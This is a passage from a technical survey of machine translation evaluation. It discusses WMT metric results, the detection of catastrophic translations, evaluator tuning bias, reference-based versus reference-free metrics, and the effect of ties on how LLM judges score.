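| Russian | 13 | 15 | 16 | 9 | 13 |

The sentinel's scores are the baseline for this table. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, calling every translation catastrophic gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). This strategy would give the sentinel's 76% for Arabic if about 61% of the translations were catastrophic, and many other evaluators got exactly the same score. Claude 4's 77% for Arabic is therefore almost no evidence that it can identify catastrophic translations, but its 73% for Serbian, where they seem to have been rare, is impressive.

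For Russian, the second annotator did no better than the sentinel. The two annotators evidently didn't agree on which translations were catastrophic, so the evaluators' low scores mean little. The human lead is clear only for Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, where some systems had produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic.

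The 17% figure for chrF in Serbian is odd if the wrong script was the main problem. A translation in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference, so its chrF score should be near zero. Perhaps many of the catastrophic translations failed in some other way, or the references or the scoring had a problem.

A developer wouldn't have learned any of this from ordinary agreement statistics. Across the 14 language pairs with references, chrF ranked far above GPT-4.1 at the segment level. If about 4% of the translations are catastrophic, as the sentinel's result suggests for Serbian, only about 8% of pairs of translations contain one. An evaluator can get most of those pairs wrong and make up for it on the rest.

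Anyone who relies on an evaluator to stop bad output should therefore test it separately on the worst translations, with the cut-off fixed beforehand. Simpler tools can catch many of these failures. A few lines of code can check the script, and a language identifier can catch output in the wrong language, although telling Egyptian Arabic from Modern Standard Arabic is harder. WMT's automatic filter had let these systems through to human evaluation because it found no major problems.

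### Systems tuned on the evaluator

Developers often use the same evaluator to build a system and later to judge it. Suppose the true quality of a system's candidate translations has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. If the system generates 128 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will typically be about 3.7 points above average. Only half of this is real quality, and the other 1.8 points are error, because choosing the highest score favours candidates that the evaluator overrates.

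Suppose a rival system does no reranking, but its translations are truly 2.5 points above the same average. The evaluator scores the tuned system 1.2 points higher than the rival, although the rival is actually better by about 0.7. As with any constant bias, adding test segments won't correct the error.

This probably explains why COMET-22's agreement rose when Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers might have tuned on an evaluator. The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy before and after:

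| Evaluator | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET-22 looks clearly worse than BLEU on all the systems but equally good on the selected ones. Both results are correct, but the result on the selected systems is a better guide for someone comparing ordinary systems, while someone whose suppliers may have tuned their systems on COMET is better served by the result on all of them.

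BLEU's scores were almost identical, which suggests that the selected systems were not simply easier to rank. But the change in systems must have had other effects too, because Command R7B, a small LLM judge that hardly anyone would use to tune a translation system, fell by 0.090.

The sentinel's rise is the most interesting result because developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems on an evaluator designed to fail. But the sentinel uses the same underlying language model as COMET-22 and was also trained on WMT ratings, so it probably has some of the same biases. If so, a developer who reranks with one version of COMET can't get an independent check from another version. A different kind of evaluator is safer, and human judgement is safer than either.

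LLM judges may soon have the same problem. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises its translation and has a language model compare the candidates in pairs. As more systems do this, LLM judges will lose the advantage that few systems are tuned to them.

An evaluator can also favour a system that uses the same model, even if nobody has tuned the system on that evaluator. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEMBA-MQM, which runs on GPT-4, often gave perfect scores to GPT-4's translations even when people had marked errors in them.

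For reranking, the relevant test is how well the evaluator chooses among the candidates the system actually generates. For a sample of sources, an expert can annotate the chosen candidate and a few others without knowing which one the evaluator chose. If generating more candidates keeps raising the evaluator's score but not the expert's, the extra candidates waste computation and may make the output worse.

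Reward training requires more caution, because the system can learn to produce translations unlike any in the validation data, and a correlation measured before training may not hold for them. The remedy is to collect new human scores at intervals during training and check whether they rise with the reward. Lavie and colleagues advise against comparing versions of a system with any evaluator used in training it.

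### The same error in different languages

WMT computes its statistics separately for each language pair, so they don't show whether a score of 0.80 means the same thing in German and Lao. Companies still average scores across languages or apply one cut-off to every language. If an evaluator scores translations with one major error at about 0.85 in German and 0.75 in Lao, a company using a cut-off of 0.80 will publish the faulty German translations and block equally faulty Lao ones.

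Human scores are a poor way to test for this, since each language has its own annotators, some stricter than others. *XQ-MEval* (2026) instead builds translations with the same number of errors in nine languages:

1. Take 102 English passages with professional translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German.
2. Have GPT-4o insert single major errors into the translations. Each is an addition, an omission, a mistranslation or a piece of untranslated text.
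3. Have native speakers reject unsuitable errors.
4. Combine the remaining errors to make versions of each translation with zero to five major errors.

An evaluator without language bias should give translations with the same number of errors about the same average score in every language. The researchers measured departures from this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the nine languages' average scores divided by their mean. For translations with one error, the coefficient was 2.5% for COMET-22, 10.0% for xCOMET-XL and 22.8% for MetricX-23. For translations with five errors, it was 7.6%, 28.7% and 24.0%, respectively.

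These figures show that the bias exists, but they can't show which evaluator is most biased, because the coefficient depends on where each scale has its zero. If an evaluator's average scores in two languages are 0.90 and 0.80, the coefficient is 5.9%. Subtracting 0.70 from every score raises it to 33% without changing any decision based on the scores. A fairer comparison would divide the gap between languages by how much one additional translation error lowers the score.

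The proposed remedy is to normalise each language's scores with the mean and standard deviation of the scores for its artificial translations, taking equal numbers from each error level. These translations are meant to be equally good in every language, so this should remove the evaluator's bias but keep the real differences between languages, which ordinary normalisation would also remove.

Across all nine languages, normalising raised the Kendall's τ between COMET-22's scores and the number of errors from 0.42 to 0.48 for single translations, and from 0.89 to 0.93 for artificial systems. The gains were smaller for some other evaluators, such as MetricX-23-QE, which went from 0.32 to 0.34 on single translations. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the means and standard deviations came from the same 102 passages as the test.

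The larger doubt is whether the translations are equally good. One major error may do more damage than another, and *XQ-MEval* has no minor errors, clumsy phrasing or grammatical mistakes. Its artificial translations are also copies of the reference with a few changes, whereas real translations usually word things differently throughout. This matters most for evaluators that compare the output with the reference. It would be sensible to start with the normalisation, then have bilingual experts check translations near the cut-off in the most important languages.

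### Challenge sets

*XQ-MEval* resembles a *challenge set*, a collection of examples made to test one weakness. A typical item has a source, a correct translation and an incorrect one, and the evaluator passes if it scores the correct one higher. Challenge sets are useful for errors that are too rare in ordinary test data to affect a correlation.

The Bremen example would make a good item. Translation B has a clumsy preposition but the right platform, while translation C is fluent but sends passengers to the wrong one. Evaluators P and Q both score B higher, so they pass. An evaluator that relies on fluency or word overlap would probably fail. The item would be easier if C were paired with a flawless translation, because the evaluator wouldn't have to weigh a serious error of meaning against a small error of style.

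Every year, WMT invites researchers, whom it calls "Breakers", to contribute such sets. The organisers mix the Breakers' examples into the main test data, and the teams that enter evaluators, called "Builders", run their evaluators on all of it. The Breakers then analyse the results for their own examples. In 2026, Breakers could submit sets for error spans, quality scores and error-free segments. Earlier sets have covered errors of meaning and texts from fields missing from the evaluators' training data.

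Lavie and colleagues list several weaknesses that the 2025 sets exposed: high scores for fluent but irrelevant text, systematic gender bias, unstable scores for very bad or unusual outputs, and poor correlation with human judgements in languages with little training data. Some evaluators with these faults may still have ranked well in the main results, where such cases are only a small part of the data.

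A developer can build a small challenge set in an afternoon. For a hospital's translations, the developer might change doses, swap "left" and "right", or delete the word "not". A hundred pairs of correct and altered translations are enough to find a serious weakness but not to measure it precisely. If an evaluator gets 90 of 100 right, its true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be from 83% to 94%.

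Challenge sets don't show how often an error occurs in practice. If an evaluator misses half of all wrong doses, the harm depends on how often the translation system gets a dose wrong. Passing a challenge set is also weaker evidence than failing one, because the examples cover only the errors that somebody thought of. Evaluators may have seen a public set in training, so keeping some examples private and writing new ones from mistakes that users report can help.

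## What reference-based and reference-free evaluators measure

An evaluator can compare an output with a reference, with the source, or with both. *xCOMET* (2023) gives an example of each pattern:

| Evaluator | Receives, besides the output | Can check |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | the reference | whether the output matches one accepted translation |
| CometKiwi | the source | whether the output means the same as the source |
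| COMET | both | both |

An evaluator that receives only the reference measures how close a translation is to one accepted answer and uses that as a proxy for correctness. It needs to handle only one language, but it cannot check whether the reference is correct. An evaluator that receives only the source must determine what a correct translation would contain, so it needs much of the translation ability it is judging.

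Suppose the reference for the Bremen sentence is again "The train to Bremen leaves today from platform 7, not from platform 4," and two systems produce these translations:

| Translation | Correct | Words in the reference | Neighbouring pairs in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform change: today's Bremen train departs from 7 instead of 4. | yes | 6 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| The train to Bergen leaves today from platform 7, not from platform 4. | no | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 |

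Word overlap strongly favours the translation with the wrong city. A metric trained on human ratings would probably recognise more of the paraphrase, and any evaluator that gives names enough weight can use the reference to detect the wrong name.

A reference-free evaluator has no reason to penalise the paraphrase for its wording. But it can find the wrong name only by reading the source carefully, because the sentence is fluent and a train to Bergen is plausible. This is easy when the source is German, because Bremen is spelled the same in German and English. If the source were Chinese, the evaluator would have to know that 不来梅 is Bremen.

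### The case against judging without a reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a reference-free evaluator is a translation system in disguise. A translation system has a function that scores a possible output y for a source x, and a search procedure that looks for an output with a high score. A reference-free evaluator M(x, y) has the same two inputs, so anyone can turn it into a translation system by searching for its favourite output:

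best output for x = the y that maximises M(x, y)

A developer can search for the translation that a reference-free evaluator scores highest, and no system can get a higher score than this output, however good its translations are. The search also works on new texts because it uses only what the system already has. A reference-based evaluator needs a reference, which the system never sees.

Prism-src is the clearest case, since it gives nearly the highest possible score to translations produced by its own underlying model. One German test sentence says that a man isn't ill and just has a bad *Kater*, which can mean "hangover" or "tomcat". Prism-src gave −1.6 to the human translation, which uses "hangover", and a much better −0.4 to its own model's translation, which says the man has a powerful cat.

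Deutsch and colleagues also found that such evaluators can underrate human translators. In the German–English data from WMT 2019, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human reference. The problem was less severe for COMET-QE, a reference-free evaluator trained on human ratings, perhaps because some of those ratings were of human translations.

In their last experiment, Deutsch and colleagues treated each evaluator's highest-scoring outputs as references. They used BERTScore to score the WMT systems by their similarity to these outputs, then compared the results with the evaluator's own scores. The average correlation was 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. They conclude that reference-free evaluation is roughly equivalent to comparing systems with a machine-made reference, and that a system that translates better than the evaluator's model will therefore lose points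 for its improvements. They recommend using these evaluators to diagnose problems but not to measure progress, and spending money on human references instead.

The formal part of this argument proves less than it seems to, because a bilingual expert who judges a translation against its source also fits the description M(x, y), and nobody thinks this makes MQM annotation worthless. An evaluator's usefulness depends on how good its judgement is, and recognising a good translation may be easier than producing one.

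The high correlations are also ambiguous, because an excellent evaluator would produce them too. The outputs it scored highest would be excellent translations, and good systems' outputs would resemble them more than bad systems' outputs do. Showing harm would require evidence that the evaluator overrates the systems that resemble its model. Agrawal and others (2021) looked for this in an earlier study of Prism-src and did not find it. Deutsch and colleagues discuss that study and reply that the bias exists even if it did not harm those rankings.

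They also did not have people rate the optimised outputs. They used reference-based metrics to show that these outputs were often average or worse, which will not persuade someone who already distrusts references. Developers can also optimise outputs for reference-based metrics, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding, although they have to guess the reference.

The concern that a reference-free evaluator may share mistakes with the translation system is harder to dismiss. The German word *Kater* can mean "tomcat" or "hangover". If the evaluator's model always interprets it as "tomcat", it will accept every translation with that mistake. A stronger model will have fewer such gaps, but developers may well be using the same model, or a similar one, to translate. A human reference adds knowledge that these models may lack.

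References are not always available, however. A company that wants to check translations before publishing them can't have people translate everything first. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) adds that references are expensive, and that for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, it isn't clear how to write one. For example, "How was your weekend?" has many good answers that have little in common.

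### The case against references

Human translators tend to follow the source's word order and choice of words, producing a style linguists call *translationese*. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) argue that scoring against such references favours systems with the same habits and penalises those whose output is more natural.

Linguists rewrote the references for the WMT 2019 English–German test set, changing as much of the wording as possible without changing the meaning. One English headline reports that the bells of St Martin's are falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The ordinary German translation keeps this order, while one paraphrase starts with the churches' problems and makes them the cause of the silence.

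They then compared three systems. One learned only from existing translations, and the other two also used text originally written in German, which makes output more natural:

| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

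With the standard reference, BLEU ranked the worst system first, almost 5 points above the second system in the table, which is good evidence of a problem. The evidence that paraphrasing the reference helps is weaker here, because gaps of 0.2 points could easily be luck. But paraphrasing also helped on the 22 systems submitted to WMT that year, raising Kendall's τ between BLEU and the human ranking from 0.72 to 0.79.

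The matching phrases suggest why. With standard references, the top system's most frequent four-token match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carry more of the meaning.

Collecting more standard references may not help. Freitag and colleagues found that BLEU had a τ of 0.75 with two standard references, slightly below the 0.76 it reached with the better of the two alone. If both translators follow the English word order, their references miss the same natural alternatives.

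Another objection is that the best systems may now translate better than the people who write the references. Kim and colleagues checked how human references ranked against the systems in MQM annotation. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the references came 6th and 9th of 19 for English–German, 8th of 15 for English–Spanish and 2nd of 15 for Japanese–Chinese. Across the three years, annotators marked at least one error in 19–87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. If a system gets right what the translator got wrong, an evaluator that treats the reference as correct will count the difference as a mistake.

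*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) argues that even a flawless reference can't settle whether a translation preserves the meaning of the source. In its example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," "his" could refer to either man. The translator who writes the reference may choose one, either because the target language's grammar requires it or out of preference. A system that keeps the ambiguity or chooses the other man hasn't made an error, but its output won't match the reference.

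Defenders of references can accept most of this, because a reference can be useful without being better than the outputs. A clumsily written reference can still reveal that an output has the wrong platform number. Freitag and colleagues' results support this. People rated the paraphrased version of the original reference as less accurate than the original (81.8 against 85.3), yet scoring against it ranked the systems better.

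Translationese in the references is a more serious reason to doubt system rankings than occasional mistakes are, because random oddities mostly average out over a large test set, while a general preference for literal translations does not.

### What the annotators saw

If annotators compare outputs with a reference instead of the source, the gold scores may favour reference-based evaluators. *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) tested whether annotators' scores depend on the reference they see. Twenty annotators rated the same 100 Chinese–English machine translations from 1 to 5 for how much of the reference's meaning they expressed. Each of four groups saw a different professional reference, and a fifth group judged the translations against the Chinese source.

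One output was "But all this is beyond the control of you." It averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control," and 2.0 in the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself." The averages over all 100 translations also differed:

| Reference shown | Average human score | BLEU with that reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
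| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Fomicheva and Specia conclude that annotators are strongly biased towards outputs that resemble the reference. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disagree in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The original evidence was that two annotators agreed slightly more when they saw the same reference (kappa of 0.197) than when they saw different ones (0.163). Ma and colleagues corrected errors in how the confidence intervals were calculated, and the difference was no longer significant. They also found that the average scores of individual annotators with the same reference differed by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 points between the highest and lowest groups.

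That last comparison is not quite fair, because an average over five people should vary less than one person's scores. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that the four group averages would typically span about 0.3 points if the references made no difference, so the choice of reference probably did affect the scores. But a preference for outputs worded like the reference is a poor explanation, since reference 4 was the least similar to the outputs by BLEU and led to the highest scores. The experiment also exaggerates any effect, because Fomicheva and Specia chose the sentences where similarity between output and reference varied most.

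Ma and colleagues then ran a better test. Professional translators corrected each machine translation, changing only what was wrong, so the corrected version kept the output's wording wherever that wording was acceptable. Crowd workers rated the outputs against these corrections and, separately, against ordinary references, with at least 15 ratings per translation. If similar wording attracts annotators, the two sets of scores should often disagree. They correlated at 0.89 for 100 Chinese–English translations and 0.85 for 70 English–Spanish ones, whereas BLEU scores correlated with the ratings against the corrections at only 0.40 and 0.59. (Kim and colleagues cite this work as further evidence of reference bias, but it found no significant evidence of it.)

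Even an unbiased annotator, however, can misjudge a translation when the reference is misleading. In the Spanish data, the source was "A straightforward man", the system produced *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man) and the reference was *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues consider both translations correct, but the two phrases differ in meaning, so the output got a low score. A reference-based evaluator that compared the same two phrases would agree with the annotators, while a reference-free evaluator that judged the output correctly from the source would appear wrong. Validation would favour the reference-based evaluator because it has the same limited information as the annotators.

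Judging against the source avoids this. It requires bilingual annotators, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites evidence that the results are more reliable overall. MQM annotators at WMT judge against the source, so when the 2023 Chinese–English references turned out to be poor, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues could replace them for their own tests in *MetricX-24* (2024) and keep the MQM scores unchanged. Any developer with source-based gold scores can also replace the references to test how much an evaluator's agreement with those scores depends on them.

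Whether evaluators use a reference may matter less for ranking whole systems. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), professional translators judged English–German systems in source-based and target-based evaluations, and the results correlated at 0.90. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.55 to 0.98, because there were so few systems.

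Source-based judging could also be biased. Freitag and colleagues suspect that their paraphrases got lower ratings partly because raters can check a translation more easily when it follows the order of the source. If so, source-based gold scores slightly favour literal translations, and evaluators trained on those scores may learn the same bias.

### Scoring the reference as a system

WMT often includes human translations among the systems it ranks, which is a problem for reference-based evaluators. If the human translation is also the reference, it gets a perfect chrF score, whatever its faults. Human evaluation has the same problem when annotators judge against a reference. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), the WMT 2019 organisers needed a second human translation to compare people with machines for German–English.

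A second reference helps test how reference errors affect scores, but their effect is still hard to isolate. The 2024 English–German data have two references, and Kim and colleagues scored the second against the first. On 73 segments where annotators marked no errors in either reference, the second had an average chrF of only 59.9. On 215 segments where only the first had marked errors, the average fell to 52.2. Those errors may not explain the fall, because CometKiwi's scores, which don't depend on the reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895. The 215 segments were probably harder to judge or to translate.

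When the only human translation is also the reference, only reference-free evaluators can give it a meaningful score. If a developer validates chrF on 14 machine systems and CometKiwi on the same 14 plus the human translation, CometKiwi's test is harder, because evaluators often misjudge human translations, as the 2020 data showed. The two evaluators should therefore be compared on the 14 machine systems alone. Scoring the human translation separately with CometKiwi is still useful because it shows whether CometKiwi underrates human writing, as Deutsch and colleagues fear.

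### Post-edited and machine-made references

WMT's 2026 references were either post-edits (corrected machine translations) or pseudo-references (generated automatically). Each language pair with references has only one type, and the test data label it. Czech–Ukrainian has no references, and the organisers planned to analyse it separately because some evaluators can't work without them.

Post-editing may well produce more accurate references than a hurried translator would, but it can favour the system whose output the editor started from. Translation B in the opening example was "Today the train for Bremen is departing off platform 7 instead of platform 4." An editor would change "off" to "from" and leave the rest. The resulting reference would contain 13 of B's 14 words but only 9 of the 12 words in translation A, even though B has an error and A has none.

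Using one system's corrected output as the reference for all the others gives that system an unfair advantage. Ma and colleagues' experiment did not have this problem, because each output had its own correction. The advantage should be largest with overlap metrics and smaller with evaluators that recognise paraphrases. Correcting drafts from a system outside the comparison reduces it, although closely related systems may still benefit. Using drafts from a different system for each segment spreads the advantage across systems. A developer can estimate the size of the advantage by having editors correct two systems' translations of the same hundred segments and checking how much the scores change when one set of corrections replaces the other as the references.

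Evaluation with pseudo-references is partly a comparison between models. If the model that wrote the reference mistranslates *Kater* as "tomcat", systems that make the same error score higher and those that correctly write "hangover" score lower. Deutsch and colleagues' objection to reference-free evaluators therefore applies here too, even though the evaluator formally receives a reference. If an automatic evaluator also chose the pseudo-reference from several candidates and is then validated with it, the evaluator's preferences affect the scores twice.

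A pseudo-reference from a strong model can also help a simple metric such as chrF, which doesn't use the source, by giving it some of the benefit of that model's translation ability. Good results would then reflect the model's quality more than chrF's. It would therefore be a mistake to treat chrF's average over language pairs with different types of reference as a property of chrF. Comparing the types is also difficult, because the language pair changes whenever the type does.

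### Hybrid evaluators

Some evaluators work with or without a reference. xCOMET can score a translation using the source, the reference or both. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 on a mixture of examples with the same three combinations of inputs. They intended this to teach the model how much weight to give each text, and to rely less on the reference when it is poor.

In the second stage of training MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues left out examples that had a reference but no source. MQM annotators had judged translations against the source, so training on their scores without the source might mislead the model. The source is also always available in WMT's task. A version that always expects a reference did slightly better on their validation data, but they chose the hybrid, which works with or without one, as their main entry because some language pairs and most of the challenge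 sets had no references.

Accepting the source doesn't guarantee that an evaluator makes much use of it. Gain and colleagues took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. An evaluator that treated the source as the authority would lower its score sharply when the source no longer matched, and much less when only the reference was wrong. These are the average scores:

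| Evaluator | Original texts | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Reference effect / source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.3 |

COMET's score hardly changed when the translation was unrelated to the source. The other two evaluators' scores fell sharply with either an unrelated source or a wrong reference, but the wrong reference lowered them more on average, even though the translation matched the source perfectly in that case.

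MetricX-24's training may partly explain this. Juraska and colleagues added artificial examples in which the output was identical to the reference and labelled them as perfect. None of their artificial examples paired a good translation with an unrelated reference, so the model had little chance to learn to ignore such references. Gain and colleagues suggest adding examples of this kind to the training data.

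The result for MetricX-24 also depends on the direction of translation. For translation into English, replacing the reference did 1.68 times as much damage as replacing the source, while for translation out of English the two did about equal damage. Gain and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on whichever text is in English. The difference may instead come from its training data. In 2019, for example, WMT's annotators judged German–English outputs against a reference but English–German outputs against the source. Testing language pairs that don't include English would help separate these explanations.

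An unrelated reference is an extreme test, since errors in real references usually affect only one name or clause. An evaluator might reject an unrelated source and still miss a changed dose. Gain and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can react to a change in the source without understanding it, and they recommend adding tests in which the error can be detected only by checking the source.

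With a hybrid evaluator, a developer can score each output twice, with and without the reference, and give a bilingual expert the segments where the two scores differ most. Some will contain errors that the evaluator missed without the reference, and others will have a faulty or unusually worded reference. Gain and colleagues similarly suggest that an LLM judge assess the output against the source before it receives the reference.

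## Evidence on judging with and without references

We can measure what a reference adds by running the same evaluator with and without it and comparing both sets of scores with the same gold scores. WMT's results contain four such pairs. Freitag and colleagues report the two from 2024, and Lavie and colleagues report the two from 2025. Each figure is the average of the evaluator's soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) for systems and its calibrated accuracy for segments.

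| Evaluator | Year | With a reference | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 2024 | 0.721 | 0.714 | 0.007 |
| xCOMET | 2024 | 0.719 | 0.695 | 0.024 |
| TASER | 2025 | 0.698 | 0.666 | 0.032 |
| MetricX-25 | 2025 | 0.633 | 0.602 | 0.031 |

TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, while the other three are trained models.

We learn much less about the effect of references by comparing different evaluators, because their models and training also differ. In the 2025 system-level results, BLEU scored 0.770 with references, below GPT-4.1 without them (0.849) but well above CometKiwi without them (0.526). References therefore look harmful in the first comparison and very useful in the second. Evaluators with similar names may not be comparable either. MetaMetrics-MT, which combines the scores of other evaluators, scored 0.725 with references and 0.684 without them in 2024,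 but its two versions combine different evaluators.

MetricX-24 is the cleanest comparison because its two entries are the same model, run with and without the reference. It also has the smallest gain.

### Where the gains come from

Nearly 90% of xCOMET's gain from using a reference in 2024 came from one of the three language pairs, Japanese–Chinese, where the reference raised its system-level agreement from 0.808 to 0.890. For English–Spanish, the reference lowered xCOMET's agreement from 0.801 to 0.791. About 70% of MetricX-24's much smaller gain also came from Japanese–Chinese.

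The Japanese–Chinese reference may have been better, since it ranked second among the 15 translations of each text, higher than the references for the other two pairs. The evaluators may also have more trouble checking Chinese against Japanese than checking German or Spanish against English.

A third possible reason is an accidental mismatch between source texts. For German and Spanish, annotators judged speech translations against an automatic transcript that contained errors, whereas the human translators had worked from error-free text. A reference could therefore accurately translate what the speaker said and still conflict with the gold scores. For Japanese–Chinese, annotators used a corrected transcript. WMT avoided this mismatch in 2026 by basing the source text, the references and the human evaluation on corrected transcripts.

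TASER's gain is less convincing than it looks. Two language pairs in the 2025 test, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no references, but TASER's developers submitted scores from both versions. The version meant for references also scored higher on these pairs, 0.633 to 0.601, the same difference of 0.032. Perhaps the two prompts differ in some other way that accounts for most of the gap.

MetricX-25 offers better evidence because its developers also entered a hybrid that works with or without a reference. The hybrid scored 0.019 higher than the reference-free version on the 14 language pairs with references and 0.006 lower on the two without. We would expect this pattern if the reference itself helped.

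References therefore probably help strong evaluators, but only a little on average. The gain could be even smaller for a model designed to work from the source alone, because a model trained with references may not have learned to make full use of the source.

### The WMT25 results

Lavie and colleagues' main results for 2025 looked like a victory for LLM judges at the system level and for much older measures at the segment level. These are some of the averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

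| Evaluator | Sees the reference | Systems (SPA) | Segments (calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, reference version | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no | 0.730 | 0.176 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
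| Translation-only sentinel | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only sentinel | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

At the segment level, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore filled the top three groups, ahead of every trained metric. A year earlier, chrF had ranked 20th of 26 evaluators overall. GPT-4.1, the best of the 12 LLM judges that the organisers prompted, came just behind a sentinel given only the translation.

The organisers suggest several possible causes. They had chosen source texts for their difficulty, the segments were longer and therefore fewer, and there were many more language pairs, with a wider range of translation quality. Their two checks, replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy and removing systems that developers might have tuned on an evaluator, concerned only system rankings, so neither could explain the surprising segment-level result. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the result needs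 further analysis.

### Ties may explain the LLM judges' result

The statistic is probably part of the explanation. The source-only sentinel's accuracy of 0.193 is the share of pairs that the annotators tied. Random scores that never tie would get about (1 − 0.193) / 2, or 0.40. Eleven of the 12 LLM judges scored below that, including Claude 4, which was among the best evaluators for ranking systems.

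Claude 4 is very unlikely to order single translations worse than chance. More plausibly, it often gives several translations the same round score. Tie calibration can't undo these ties, so the judge is marked wrong on every pair that it ties but the annotators don't. This mattered less in 2024, when annotators used MQM and tied 43–68% of pairs. In 2025, most of the gold scores came from ESA, which produces fewer ties.

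The two language pairs without references support this explanation. Annotators tied about 33% of translation pairs in these languages, and all 12 LLM judges had higher segment accuracy than on the other 14 language pairs. Claude 4 scored 0.419 compared with 0.352, and Command R7B scored 0.373 compared with 0.248. Trained reference-free evaluators, which give continuous scores, had nearly the same accuracy on both groups. CometKiwi scored 0.485 compared with 0.484, and the reference-free MetricX-25 scored 0.514 compared with 0.524. The languages also differ between the groups, so these results don't prove the explanation.

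GEMBA-v2 also shows that LLM judges don't always do badly on segments. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than GPT-4.1, but its segment accuracy was higher (0.533 against 0.489).

Llama 4 Maverick's calibrated accuracy of 0.176 should be impossible, because calibrated accuracy can't be lower than the share of human ties, which is 0.193. The same problem appears on the two pairs without references, where its accuracy is 0.301 and the share of ties is 0.333. Perhaps some of its scores were missing and counted as wrong, or the calibration didn't work as described. Until someone checks this, the low segment-level results for LLM judges are poor evidence that these judges need references.

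In 2026, WMT changed its segment-level statistic to Pairwise Difference Pearson, which doesn't require an evaluator to reproduce human ties. In the official results that Tencent reproduces in *Hy-MT3*, an LLM judge ranked first at both the segment and system levels. This also fits the explanation, but the judges, languages and references had changed too.

### Why overlap metrics beat trained ones

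Ties can't explain why YiSi-1 and chrF did better than COMET-22 and MetricX-25, since all four have continuous scores. This unexpected gap is much smaller, though, with YiSi-1 leading COMET-22 by only 0.019.

Trained metrics may do worse in languages for which they have seen few human ratings. One of the 2025 challenge sets contains 12,768 human ratings of translations in 11 language pairs involving African languages. On these, chrF performed about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry. chrF matches characters against a reference, which requires almost no knowledge of the language and is therefore an advantage in languages that trained metrics model poorly.

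Long passages may have hurt the trained metrics too, but there is little evidence for this. The SEGALE-QE entry extends MetricX to long texts by splitting them into sentences, aligning each with its source and averaging the scores. Its segment accuracy was 0.509, lower than the 0.524 of the reference-free MetricX-25, which does not split texts this way.

### How much a poor reference costs

Lavie and colleagues also compared language pairs with good and poor references. In five pairs, human evaluators had ranked the reference alone in first place: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and apparently Japanese–Chinese. In three others, it ranked around the middle: 9th to 11th of 19 for English–Russian, 11th to 13th of 19 for English–Chinese and 9th to 12th of 21 for Czech–German. The table shows how each evaluator's system-level agreement differed between the two groups.

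| Evaluator | Sees the reference | Change where references were poor |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| AyaExpanse-32B | no | +0.137 |
| Command R7B | no | +0.201 |

The measures that rely entirely on the reference lost about 0.15. COMET-22, which also sees the source, lost far less.

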